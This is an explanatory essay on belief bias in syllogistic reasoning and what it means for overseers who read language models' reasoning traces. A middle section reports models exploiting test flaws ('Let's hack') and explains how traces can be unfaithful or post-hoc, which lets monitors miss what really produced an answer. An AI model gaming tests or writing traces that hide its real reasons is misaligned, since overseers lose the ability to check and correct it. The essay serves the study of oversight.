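# Belief bias in language model reasoning traces and what it means for overseeing reasoning

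## What belief bias is and what a reasoning trace is used for

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable when the task is to judge whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Psychologists have reported it in people since the 1920s. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found it in most of the language models tested. Many current models write out a line of reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Developers read these traces, or have other models read them, to check what the models are doing. The usefulness of this check depends on what makes an argument good and on what a written argument reveals about the process behind an answer.

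### Validity and believability

An argument has premises, the statements it starts from, and a conclusion, the statement that someone draws from them. A syllogism, as Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, define it, consists of two premises and a conclusion that relate three categories. The categories in the following example are mammals, things that walk, and whales:

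> All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore, whales walk.

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. The whale argument is valid because if all whales are mammals and all mammals walk, then all whales walk. In set notation, if A ⊆ B and B ⊆ C, then A ⊆ C. The premise that all mammals walk is false, but the argument is still valid because validity doesn't depend on whether the premises are actually true.

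Believability is how well a conclusion fits what the reader or model already takes to be true. Nobody who knows what a whale is believes that whales walk. Compare an argument that Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, take from earlier work by Markovits and Nantel:

> All flowers have petals. All roses have petals. Therefore, all roses are flowers.

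The conclusion is true, and many people endorse the argument for that reason. It is invalid all the same. On these premises flowers and roses both fall inside the class of things with petals (A ⊆ C and B ⊆ C), which leaves open whether they overlap, whether one contains the other, or whether they have nothing in common. To show that a form of argument is invalid, it is enough to find one instance with true premises and a false conclusion. *Understanding responses of people with ASD in diverse reasoning tasks*, a formal study of reasoning in autistic people, contains one: all insects need oxygen, mice need oxygen, therefore mice are insects. The form is the same and only the subject matter has changed. The roses argument would be valid if its first premise were "everything with petals is a flower", and a reader who already knows that roses are flowers can easily fail to notice that no such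 premise is there. (The premise that is there happens to be false, since the flowers of grasses have no petals. That is not what is wrong with the argument.)

An argument can be valid or invalid, and its conclusion can be believable or unbelievable, which gives four kinds of problem. *How to Get Rid of the Belief Bias* (Macchi, Poli and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the crow example below from earlier research.

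| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | All birds have wings. All crows are birds. Therefore, all crows have wings. *(congruent)* | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore, whales walk. *(incongruent)* |
| **Invalid** | All flowers have petals. All roses have petals. Therefore, all roses are flowers. *(incongruent)* | All insects need oxygen. All mice need oxygen. Therefore, all mice are insects. *(congruent)* |

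In a congruent problem, validity and believability point to the same answer, so a reader who ignores the logic and goes by belief alone still answers correctly. Incongruent problems, where the two point to opposite answers, expose the bias. In the first experiment of Evans and colleagues, with 24 students, participants accepted 92% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions and 8% of those with unbelievable ones. People also make logical errors for reasons unrelated to belief, so a single mistake is weak evidence of bias. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* therefore pairs the problems and counts a response as biased only when a person fails the incongruent problem but solves the congruent problem paired with it.

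Belief bias is one kind of content effect, a change in a reasoner's answers caused by a problem's subject matter when its logical form stays the same. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) lists other content effects that psychologists have found in people, including in probability estimates, where existing beliefs can override statistical evidence.

Trippas and colleagues note that relying on belief to judge an argument is thought to be adaptive in many circumstances. For example, someone who reads in a newspaper that whales walk has good reason to doubt the argument for that claim. Relying on belief becomes a mistake when the task is to assess the form of an argument, as in a court of law, or when the belief is wrong. In motivated reasoning, people defend beliefs that matter to them, but belief bias can also occur with beliefs that hardly anyone cares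 about, such as that roses are flowers.

Answering from prior knowledge is an error only when the instructions rule it out. Evans and colleagues told their participants to treat everything in the passage as true and to say "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. Answering from prior knowledge under those instructions is premise override. Macchi and colleagues doubt that people always take the instructions as the experimenter meant them. Someone who agrees that roses are flowers may be granting an obvious shared fact, as people do in conversation, and a "no" to the whale problem may mean only that whales do not walk. On that account, the participant has misunderstood the question rather than failed at logic, but the result is the same for anyone who has to rely on the answer.

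### Why models write reasoning down, and who reads it

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards its answer. The first traces came from users prompting ordinary chat models to think step by step, which often improved their performance on hard problems. Reasoning models learn to write traces through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt many problems and are rewarded for good final answers. This strengthens whatever text tended to lead up to those answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, points out that this reward affects the trace only indirectly, to the extent that changing the trace helps the model reach a rewarded answer.

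A reasoning trace helps a model by serving as working memory, much like the carried digits in long multiplication. Nearly all leading models use the Transformer, a type of network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, information travels upward through a stack of layers. A result that emerges near the top can reach the lower layers only if the model writes it out as a token and takes that token in at the next step. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently long chain of serial steps has to pass through the trace.

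A model can judge a short chain of reasoning, such as a three-line syllogism, without writing anything, so a trace about whales may be optional and not where the model did its reasoning. Design changes could also let models do more reasoning without writing. Fortune (2026) reported alarm among safety experts that other companies would build on OpenAI's use of looped Transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly, until models' reasoning became opaque.

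An overseer is any person or system that checks a model's reasoning, and a monitor is a model that does this job. Overseers read traces because they can learn little from the answer alone. Korbak and colleagues report that models that exploit a flaw in a test often write beforehand that they will do so, in words as plain as "Let's hack". Traces have also helped developers notice when a test result was unlikely to reflect how the model would behave in ordinary use. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitors that read the trace did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. A monitor can read far more traces than human staff could, and flag the suspicious ones so that someone can block the action, replace it or look more closely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitoring of this kind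 wherever the model uses tools, both inside and outside the company. But it also reports that monitorability, meaning how well an overseer can detect a given behaviour by reading the trace, has fallen since GPT-5.6 Sol.

A reasoning trace is not necessarily a record of how the model reached its answer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an intermediate product that a model learns to write because it helps produce the output. Training for good answers does not specifically reward including the information a monitor needs. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) questions whether traces that improve performance mean what they appear to mean to a reader. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) objects to the name because it creates false confidence. The name is still in use, and it seems harmless as a label for the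 text as long as nobody takes it as evidence of where the answer came from.

### Three questions about a trace

An overseer may read a reasoning trace to find out whether the answer is right, whether the written argument is sound, or whether the trace reflects the process that produced the answer. An overseer who has a correct answer to compare against can check whether the model's answer is right without the trace.

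A trace is sound, in the sense that matters for oversight, if each written step follows from the steps before it and is either true or permitted by the premises. Logic textbooks use "sound" only for valid arguments with true premises, and no correct treatment of the whale problem could meet that standard.

Faithfulness is how accurately a trace reflects what produced the answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. It gives the example of a judge who consults a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge has good reason to act on it.

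Suppose a model receives the whale problem with the instruction to assume the premises. The model writes that whales are mammals, that all mammals walk, that whales therefore walk, and that the argument is valid. The answer is right and the trace is sound, but we can't tell from the text alone whether the trace is faithful. Psychologists have published this syllogism many times, so the model might have learned the answer from their papers and then written the same steps, word for word, to fit it. That would be post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes after the answer is effectively settled and which justifies the answer rather than producing it.

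Suppose the model writes that whales live in the sea and have no legs, so the conclusion is false, and therefore the argument is invalid. The answer is wrong, and the last step does not follow. The trace may still be entirely faithful, because it states the disbelief that produced the answer. The same disbelief could also produce a trace that never mentions it. The model might object that the second premise has "whales" rather than "all whales" and give that as its reason for answering "invalid". An overseer would then see a pedantic objection and no sign of the belief behind it.

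A model can also reach the right answer through bad steps, for instance if it arrives at "valid" by noting that the ancestors of whales had legs. It can also reason soundly and still give the wrong answer, for instance if it derives that whales walk and then answers "invalid". In that case, something other than the written steps must have determined the answer. Anwar and colleagues have collected examples from leading systems in which the answer or action does not match the visible reasoning before it.

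Annotators find many of these mixtures in real traces. For *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), they checked 2,044 steps in 437 traces from tasks whose answers had to come from a supplied text. Of the traces with at least one step that the text did not support, 49.5% still reached the right answer. Pham and colleagues chose traces on which three automatic judges had disagreed, so that figure is not a rate for traces in general. One of their error types includes steps that bring in outside knowledge, which is premise override within a single step. Their standard, which they call "context faithfulness", is close to soundness. They distinguish it from whether a step reflects the model's own process, since a step can pass either test and fail the other.

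Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, had two experts label traces from four lightweight models, and compared the labels with the answers:

| | Faithful trace | Unfaithful trace |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | 605 | 185 |
| **Wrong answer** | 189 | 204 |

The experts judged the trace unfaithful for nearly a quarter of the right answers and faithful for almost half of the wrong ones. These labels are somewhat uncertain because nobody can observe the process that a faithful trace is supposed to reflect. The experts relied instead on signs in the text, such as skipped steps and contradictions, which are also signs of unsound reasoning. Every test of faithfulness relies on a proxy, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains, and the result can depend on which proxy is used.

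Belief bias complicates all three questions because it can affect both the model that writes a trace and whoever checks it. A model may drop the premise about mammals because it conflicts with what the model learned about whales in training. A person or monitor who knows that roses are flowers may accept a faulty trace that argues for this from petals, and one who knows that whales do not walk may look for a fault in a valid trace that concludes they do. *Why are we not evaluating multiple competing hypotheses in ecology and evolution?* describes a similar risk for scientists, who may examine results they expected less rigorously than results that surprised them. If the writer and the checker hold the same belief, as two language models with similar training data often will, the checker may well repeat the writer's mistake.

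## The 1983 syllogism experiments and what people said while reasoning

When Evans and colleagues measured belief bias in 1983, they also tape-recorded the reasons people gave for their answers. Psychologists disagreed at the time about whether such reasons show how a person reached an answer or whether people make them up afterwards. The recordings bear on that debate because the researchers could compare each person's stated reasons with their answers.

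### Design and acceptance rates

Many earlier studies of belief bias had poor controls. Around 1980, the psychologist Revlin and colleagues argued that the bias was weak after accounting for how people read premises. Someone who reads "All A are B" may take it to mean that all B are A as well. Few people make that mistake with "All dogs are animals", because they know that some animals aren't dogs. Subject matter can therefore change a person's answer by changing how they read the premises, even if they then reason flawlessly.

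Evans and colleagues removed this possibility by using only premises that mean the same in either direction. "No A are B" is equivalent to "No B are A", and "Some C are B" to "Some B are C". From these two premises it follows that some C are not A, since the C that are B cannot be A. It does not follow that some A are not C, because every A might be a C. Putting real terms in place of the letters gave four kinds of problem, as in this set about smoking:

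| | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | No cigarettes are inexpensive. Some addictive things are inexpensive. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. |
| Valid, unbelievable | No addictive things are inexpensive. Some cigarettes are inexpensive. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. |
| Invalid, believable | No addictive things are inexpensive. Some cigarettes are inexpensive. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. |
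| Invalid, unbelievable | No cigarettes are inexpensive. Some addictive things are inexpensive. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. |

People also tend to accept conclusions that share words such as "some" and "no" with the premises, which psychologists call the atmosphere effect. When the premises contain "no" and "some", people lean towards conclusions of the form "some are not". Every conclusion had that form, so the effect could not raise acceptance for one kind of problem more than another.

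In the first experiment, the premises were in passages of about 80 words, written like news articles on police dogs, foreign aid, smoking or wealth. Each of the 24 students judged one problem of every kind, each on a different topic. They saw one conclusion at a time because the multiple-choice answers in Revlin's work had made the conflict between logic and belief unclear. For example, one of Revlin's problems supposedly required people to override their beliefs to choose "Some Arabian sheiks are not U.S. governors", but that conclusion is true.

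Two later experiments, also with students, repeated the design with further controls. These are the percentages of conclusions that people accepted as valid:

| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (24 people) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| Second experiment (64 people) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| Third experiment (32 people) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

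When logic and belief conflicted, people answered correctly only 27%, 48% and 43% of the time in the three experiments. Overall, people still accepted more valid than invalid conclusions. In the first experiment, though, this difference came entirely from the unbelievable conclusions, because people accepted believable ones equally often whether or not they followed from the premises.

Some of this apparent logical skill might have come from shortcuts. One possible shortcut was the order of the terms, which depends on the syllogism's figure and can sway people regardless of validity. In the first experiment, the valid conclusions always ran from C to A and the invalid ones from A to C, and earlier research suggested that people prefer the C-to-A order after such premises. The second experiment used both orders for both kinds of problem, and the order made no significant difference. People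 could also have matched words, because "some" stood before the same term in the premises and the conclusion of valid problems but not of invalid ones. For half the problems in the third experiment, Evans and colleagues rearranged the premises ("No B are A. Some B are C.") so that matching could not help, and people did about as well as before.

The third experiment also had stricter instructions, repeated at the end, to say "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed logically from the statements in the passage. People still accepted two thirds of the invalid, believable conclusions. Evans and colleagues conclude that anyone who failed to take on the logical task was unable to do so, not just unsure what the task was. That inference seems hasty, because a person can be told twice that a conclusion must follow logically and still not understand what "follow" means.

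### The dispute over spoken reasons

The suspicion that people invent their reasons came from a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other". Only an A without a 3 can break the rule, so the only cards worth checking are A, which meets the "if" part, and 7, which contradicts the "then" part, as Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics* explains. More than 90% of Wason's participants got the puzzle wrong, according to Nautilus. One of them was unhappy with the choice but would have made it again.

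Many people choose A and 3. In 1975, Wason and Evans attributed this to a habit of picking the cards that the rule names. If the rule is "if there is an A on one side, there is not a 3 on the other", the same habit gives the right answer, and people explained that these cards could prove the rule false. With the original rule, they picked the same cards but explained that these could prove it true. Wason and Evans proposed that people chose the cards with one kind of thinking and justified the choice with another. *Reasoning, Biases and Dual Processes* (2016) credits Wason's puzzles with leading to the first dual-process theory of reasoning, and Evans and Stanovich (2013) note that such theories have since become a major focus of research.

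Evans and Wason (1976) tested the idea by telling separate groups that different solutions to a reasoning problem were correct, then asking each group to justify its solution. People found reasons for whichever solution they got, and were generally very confident in them. A fluent and confident justification is therefore poor evidence that an answer is right. But these people were defending answers the experimenters had given them, and someone can be good at that and still know the reasons for their own answers.

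Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often do not know what caused their own judgments. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it had mattered, virtually everyone said no.

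Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment by Maier, whose participants had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. Maier casually set one cord swinging as he walked around the room, and people typically thought of making a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third reported the hint, even under persistent questioning. Some participants had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which did not help them solve the problem. All of them credited the twirling and denied that the swinging cord had played any part. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people who have to name a cause pick one that seems plausible, so they are sometimes right, but only when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

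Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that a report's reliability depends on what the experimenter asks for and when. In their model, people can report what they are attending to because it is in short-term memory, which briefly holds a few items. They cannot report steps that have become automatic, because those steps leave nothing there. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 mentally can report the intermediate product 315, but someone adding 3 and 4 cannot say how the 7 came to mind. Thinking aloud puts into words what is already in a person's attention, which may slow the work slightly but should not change its course. Explaining is different because it makes the person look for connections they may not have considered while solving the problem.

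By this standard, researchers in many of the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed asked too late, or asked about something participants had never paid attention to, such as why they had behaved differently from people in another group. Ericsson and Simon also point to a neglected finding from Maier's experiment, that people who described the pendulum idea as arriving in a single step did not remember the hint, but everyone who described several steps did. In a card-sorting experiment by Dulany and O'Connell, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) adds the objection that Nisbett and Wilson's participants may have been responding to cues about what the experimenters expected.

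The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson grant that people know what they are attending to and what intermediate results they have reached. Ericsson and Simon accept that people often guess when they have no memory to consult. A participant in the smoking problem might truthfully report thinking about how addictive cigarettes are without knowing that this thought had determined their answer. Evans (2014), in *Rationality and the illusion of choice*, still held that people do not know the reasons for their decisions and often rationalise them.

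### What people cited and what they answered

Evans and colleagues scored each transcript on whether the person mentioned both of the premises that mattered to the logic, and whether they mentioned anything irrelevant, either from elsewhere in the passage or from outside it. A transcript could meet both criteria. The scores record only what people mentioned, not whether they reasoned well from it.

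To find out whether speaking changed the answers, they split the 64 people in the second experiment into four equal groups. One group read the passages and explained each answer afterwards, another did the same with bare premises, a third read the passages and thought aloud, and the last read the passages and gave no reasons. Acceptance rates did not differ significantly, though groups of 16 could have revealed only large differences. (For invalid, believable conclusions the rates ran from 44% with bare premises to 75% with thinking aloud.)

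The three groups that spoke also mentioned much the same things. Ericsson and Simon would expect thinking aloud to reflect people's reasoning more accurately than explaining it afterwards. So either the later explanations were more accurate than one might fear, or people were already justifying themselves as they thought aloud.

Reasons and answers went together most clearly in valid problems with unbelievable conclusions. These are the numbers of people in the second experiment:

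| | Accepted the conclusion | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Cited both premises | 24 | 1 |
| Did not cite both | 5 | 18 |

Mentions of irrelevant information showed the opposite pattern. Fourteen of the 19 people who rejected the conclusion mentioned some, compared with 4 of the 29 who accepted it.

These numbers could arise in two ways. Attention to the premises may have led people to the logical answer, or people may have settled on an answer first and then looked for support. The second is possible because the premises support "yes" and common knowledge about cigarettes supports "no". Evans and colleagues point out that each explanation calls for a different conditional probability.

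If people chose an answer first and then rationalised it, the relevant figure is how often those who gave each answer cited both premises. In the table, 24 of the 29 people who accepted the conclusion did so (83%), compared with 1 of the 19 who rejected it (5%). If the reasons people gave were the real basis of their answers, the relevant figure is how often they accepted the conclusion, given what they cited. Of the 25 people who cited both premises, 24 accepted it (96%), compared with 5 of the other 23 (22%). Both pairs of percentages come from the same four counts, so more data of this kind would make them more precise without showing which reading is right.

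Evans and colleagues calculated the figures both ways for the three experiments together. On the assumption that the reasons were real, these are the acceptance rates:

| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited both premises | 91% | 79% | 70% | 25% |
| Did not cite both | 86% | 31% | 77% | 3% |
| Cited irrelevant information | 91% | 31% | 81% | 5% |
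| Did not cite any | 86% | 68% | 69% | 11% |

People who cited irrelevant information went largely by belief. The results for people who cited both premises (the top row) matter more to anyone who has to judge reasoning by how it looks. These people did much better on valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, but they still accepted 70% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, hardly fewer than everyone else. They were also the most likely to accept an argument that was both invalid and unbelievable. In the second experiment, six people made that error, and all six had cited both premises and nothing irrelevant. Evans and colleagues infer that these six ignored their beliefs, reasoned from the premises and made a logical mistake.

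The link between reasons and answers was weaker in the third experiment, where everyone thought aloud. People who accepted the valid, unbelievable conclusions again cited the premises more often, but the difference was not significant. People mentioned irrelevant information about equally often whichever answer they gave. The participants also did not divide into those who followed logic and those who followed belief. Each judged two valid, unbelievable problems with differently arranged premises. Of the 16 who accepted the first conclusion, 9 accepted the other, and of the 16 who rejected the first, 8 accepted the other.

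To get further, Evans and colleagues looked at whether people mentioned the premises or the conclusion first. They used only the think-aloud transcripts, since people who explain an answer afterwards need not follow the order in which they thought. The last two columns show how often people went with belief when it conflicted with logic:

| Order of mention | Share of transcripts | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable |
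|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion only | about 40% | 70% | 73% |
| Conclusion, then premises | about 29% | 48% | 78% |
| Premises, then conclusion | about 26% | 30% | 54% |

People who started from the premises followed their beliefs least often, which is hard to explain if everything they said was rationalisation. Evans and colleagues conclude that what people said partly reflected how they reasoned and was partly a rationalisation of their answers. Even so, people who started from the premises on invalid problems with believable conclusions gave the wrong answer more than half the time.

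People who mentioned only the conclusion also went with belief more often when logic agreed with it (86% and 98% of the time) than when it did not (70% and 73%). The premises must therefore have influenced some of their answers, even though they didn't mention them. Ericsson and Simon quote an older warning by the psychologist Karl Duncker that a protocol is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains".

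A reviewer of the paper suggested that odd premises, rather than the false conclusion, might have led people to reject valid arguments, since a valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise. The order in which people mentioned the premises and conclusion counts against this as the main cause. Most people started from the conclusion on these problems, and 70% of those who started from the premises correctly accepted the conclusion.

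The order in which people mention the premises and conclusion is only a correlate of how they reason. Lambell, Evans and Handley (1999), in *Belief bias, logical reasoning and presentation order on the syllogistic evaluation task*, tried to direct people's attention to the premises or to the conclusion. This did not change the influence of belief, although people reasoned less logically in one condition when they saw the conclusion first. Starting from the premises may therefore indicate careful reasoning more than it reduces belief bias.

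### Why belief mattered more for invalid arguments

In all three experiments, believability affected acceptance of invalid arguments more than acceptance of valid ones. In the first, it raised acceptance by 84 percentage points for invalid arguments and 46 for valid ones. The increases were 53 and 24 points in the second experiment and 61 and 38 in the third, where the interaction between believability and validity fell just short of statistical significance. Later researchers have disputed whether differences between percentages are the right measure, but psychologists first tried to explain the pattern as reported.

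One explanation, selective scrutiny, is that people accept a conclusion they believe without checking it and examine the logic only when they disbelieve it. Evans and colleagues compare this with a finding by Lord, Lepper and Ross that people accept research they agree with and criticise the methods of studies they disagree with. If selective scrutiny fully explained the results, people who began with the conclusion would have gone on to the premises much more often when the conclusion was unbelievable. They did so in 31% of the think-aloud transcripts for unbelievable conclusions and 27% for believable ones, a difference too small to account for the interaction. Belief also had a stronger effect on invalid, believable problems among people who had mentioned the premises, and so had presumably checked the logic.

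Another explanation is misinterpreted necessity. When a conclusion was invalid in these experiments, the premises left it open rather than contradicting it. Someone who does not realise that a valid conclusion must be true, not just possibly true, may then feel free to go by belief. When the argument is valid, the premises give a definite answer that can outweigh belief. On this account, instructions that stress necessity should weaken the interaction, and it was somewhat weaker in the third experiment.

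Evans and colleagues also thought their materials might be a cause. A separate group had rated the believable conclusions close to the top of a seven-point scale, but the unbelievable ones only about a point below the middle. Believable conclusions may therefore have influenced people towards "yes" more than unbelievable ones influenced them towards "no". The data could not distinguish this explanation from misinterpreted necessity.

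Newstead, Pollard and colleagues (1992), in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, tested selective scrutiny against misinterpreted necessity by using only determinate syllogisms, in which the premises either establish the conclusion or rule it out. Selective scrutiny predicts that the interaction will remain, because people should still skip the check on believable conclusions. Misinterpreted necessity predicts that it will disappear, because the premises never leave the conclusion undecided. The interaction disappeared in both experiments that made this comparison.

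The result also fitted a version of mental models theory, in which people reason by imagining a situation that makes the premises true. Three further experiments favoured that theory. Newstead and colleagues conclude that people try to build a model of the premises, but do not look for other models if a believable conclusion fits the first.

In the smoking problem, a reader might picture various expensive addictive things alongside some cheap cigarettes. "Some addictive things are not cigarettes" is true in that picture. To see that the conclusion does not follow from the premises, the reader has to imagine that every addictive thing is an expensive cigarette, but a believable conclusion gives them no reason to try. A person who stops at the first picture has still reasoned from the premises and can honestly cite both, as many people who accepted invalid but believable conclusions in 1983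 did. Their mistake was failing to consider an alternative picture, and a record of their reasoning will not contain that alternative.

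## Does belief weaken reasoning or only shift the answer?

In experiments from 1983, people seemed worse at telling valid from invalid arguments when they believed the conclusion. Psychologists have tried to explain this with selective scrutiny, misinterpreted necessity and mental models theory. Since 2010, they have disputed whether belief affects this ability at all. People may judge arguments equally well whatever the conclusion, but be readier to say "valid" when it is believable. Researchers cannot tell from acceptance rates alone whether people reason worse or are just readier to say "valid". They also need a theory of how people turn an impression of an argument into an answer.

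### Sensitivity and the cut-off

Signal detection theory, which psychologists had long used to study perception and memory, separately measures how well a reader tells valid arguments from invalid ones (sensitivity) and how readily the reader calls an argument valid (response bias). The theory assumes that each argument seems more or less strong to the reader. Valid arguments seem stronger on average, but some seem weak and some invalid ones seem strong, so the impressions form two overlapping bell curves. The reader says "valid" whenever an argument seems stronger than some cut-off. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in units of their spread. Response bias depends on where the reader puts the cut-off, and *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* notes that task demands or personal preference can move the cut-off without changing sensitivity.

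Let H be the share of valid arguments that a person accepts and F the share of invalid ones. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve: z(.5) is 0, z(.841) is 1 and z(.977) is 2. If both curves have the same spread, sensitivity is

d' = z(H) − z(F)

The formula works because the cut-off cancels out. If the invalid curve is centred at 0, the valid curve at d', and the cut-off is at c, then z(H) = d' − c and z(F) = −c. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) leaves d'.

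Now take a reader whose sensitivity is 1 for every kind of argument, but who uses a lower cut-off when the conclusion is believable:

| | Cut-off | H | F | H − F | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable conclusions | −1 | .977 | .841 | .136 | 1 |
| Unbelievable conclusions | 0.5 | .691 | .309 | .382 | 1 |

For decades, researchers measured the effect of belief on reasoning with the interaction index, which is H − F for believable conclusions minus H − F for unbelievable ones. For this reader, the index is .136 − .382, or about −.25. Only the reader's cut-off has moved, but a researcher using the index would conclude that the reader reasons much worse about believable conclusions, and more data would make the researcher more confident in that mistake. H − F shrinks because the reader accepts nearly all believable conclusions, and H cannot rise above 1 however lenient the reader becomes.

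Another common measure, the gap in accuracy between congruent and incongruent problems, is even less informative about sensitivity. Rotello and Heit (2014), in *The neural correlates of belief bias*, work through the algebra. Write B for believable and U for unbelievable, and assume equal numbers of valid and invalid problems. Accuracy on congruent problems is the average of H_B and 1 − F_U, and accuracy on incongruent problems is the average of H_U and 1 − F_B. The difference between them is

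(H_B + F_B)/2 − (H_U + F_U)/2

That is how much more often the person says "valid" to believable conclusions than to unbelievable ones. It is 41 percentage points for the reader in the table. It would be zero for someone who reasoned perfectly about believable conclusions and tossed a coin over unbelievable ones.

Rotello and Heit also show that the gap can appear without any beliefs at all. In an experiment with abstract problems, researchers told one group that 85% of the conclusions were valid and another group that 15% were, when the true figure was 50% for both. Treating the first group's answers as if they concerned believable conclusions, and the second group's as if they concerned unbelievable ones, gives 74% accuracy on "congruent" problems and 44% on "incongruent" ones. (The belief bias scores for language models in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural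 Language Perspectives* come from the same subtraction.)

### What the 1983 figures can settle

It would be convenient if replacing the index with d' made the 1983 effect disappear, but it does not. Applying the formula to the acceptance rates of Evans and colleagues gives these values:

| | d', believable | d', unbelievable |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 0.00 | 1.30 |
| Second experiment | 0.67 | 1.43 |
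| Third experiment | 0.90 | 1.63 |

For example, the 0.90 for the third experiment is z(.91) − z(.67), or 1.34 − 0.44. At face value, belief weakened reasoning, and in the first experiment it left people unable to tell valid arguments from invalid ones at all.

One reason not to take the table at face value is that small samples matter more when rates are close to 0 or 1, where a small change in the rate changes z a lot. The 1.63 depends on people having accepted only 6% of invalid, unbelievable conclusions. If they had accepted 12%, it would have been 1.25.

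The rates also pool the answers of many people. Trippas and colleagues give the example of two people who both have a d' of 1 but use different cut-offs. The stricter one accepts 31% of valid and 7% of invalid arguments, and the more lenient one accepts 84% and 50%. Averaging their rates gives 57% and 28%, which corresponds to a d' of only 0.76. If people's cut-offs vary more for believable conclusions than for unbelievable ones, pooling will make sensitivity look lower for believable conclusions, even if each person is equally sensitive to both.

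However, pooling alone seems unlikely to explain the third experiment. Suppose everyone's true d' was 1.63 and everyone used the same cut-off for unbelievable conclusions. For pooling to lower the figure for believable conclusions to 0.90, people's cut-offs for believable conclusions would need a standard deviation of about 1.5, nearly the whole distance between the two curves.

But d' also assumes that both curves have the same spread. If impressions of valid arguments vary more than those of invalid ones, d' comes out too high for people with strict cut-offs and too low for people with lenient ones. People are strict about unbelievable conclusions and lenient about believable ones, so this difference in spread would produce the pattern in the table. A single pair of rates cannot show whether the spreads are equal.

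### Confidence ratings

To learn more about the two curves, researchers ask people how confident they are, for example on a six-point scale from "very sure invalid" to "very sure valid". Counting only the top rating as acceptance gives H and F for a very strict cut-off, counting the top two gives them for a looser one, and so on, up to five pairs. A plot of H against F is a receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. Changing the cut-off moves a person along one ROC, whereas changing their sensitivity puts them on a different one. The interaction index treats two conditions as equal when H − F is the same in both, so it assumes that ROCs are straight lines with a slope of 1. Signal detection theory predicts that they are curved. Hayes, Heit and Rotello (2014), in *Memory, reasoning, and categorization*, point out that memory researchers also used to subtract F from H, and that the straight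 line this method requires rarely fits memory data.

In 2010, Dube, Rotello and Heit collected confidence ratings for syllogisms and found curved ROCs. In their second experiment, people accepted 86% of valid and 61% of invalid arguments when the conclusions were believable, and 68% and 32% when they were unbelievable. The index is again negative, at −.11. But the points for both kinds of conclusion lay close to a single curve, and Dube and colleagues concluded that belief bias is only a response bias. If they are right, theorists had spent nearly thirty years explaining an artefact, because almost every theory of belief bias predicts a difference in sensitivity.

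Klauer and Kellen replied in 2011 in defence of an older model that Klauer had developed with Musch and Naumer. In that model there are no graded impressions of strength. A person either detects whether an argument is valid or guesses. Let D_v and D_i be the chances of detecting that a valid argument is valid and that an invalid one is invalid, and let g be the chance of guessing "valid". Then

H = D_v + (1 − D_v)g and F = (1 − D_i)g

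As g changes, H and F trace a straight line. Belief can change the guessing, the detection or both. Klauer and Kellen reanalysed old and new data and argued that the ROC is straight when people only answer "valid" or "invalid", as they do in most studies. They also argued that the older model fits better and that belief bias is more than a response bias. Curved ROCs from confidence ratings are weak evidence against this, because asking people for their confidence may change how they decide.

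Trippas and colleagues tried to settle the question with a meta-analysis of 22 studies and 993 people, all with confidence ratings. Their statistical model gave each person, each form of syllogism and each study its own values instead of pooling the answers. Average sensitivity was .62 for believable conclusions (95% interval .46 to .78) and .67 for unbelievable ones (.52 to .83). The data made a difference of practically zero (no more than .01 either way) about seven times as probable as it was under their starting assumptions. However, those assumptions allowed for very large differences, and the intervals are wide, so the result counts against a large average effect but does not rule out a modest one.

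The two curves had nearly equal spreads, so d' is a fair measure as long as researchers do not pool data across people. When Trippas and colleagues deliberately ignored differences among people and among syllogisms, the valid curve for unbelievable conclusions appeared 21% wider than the invalid one. Earlier studies may have found unequal spreads for the same reason.

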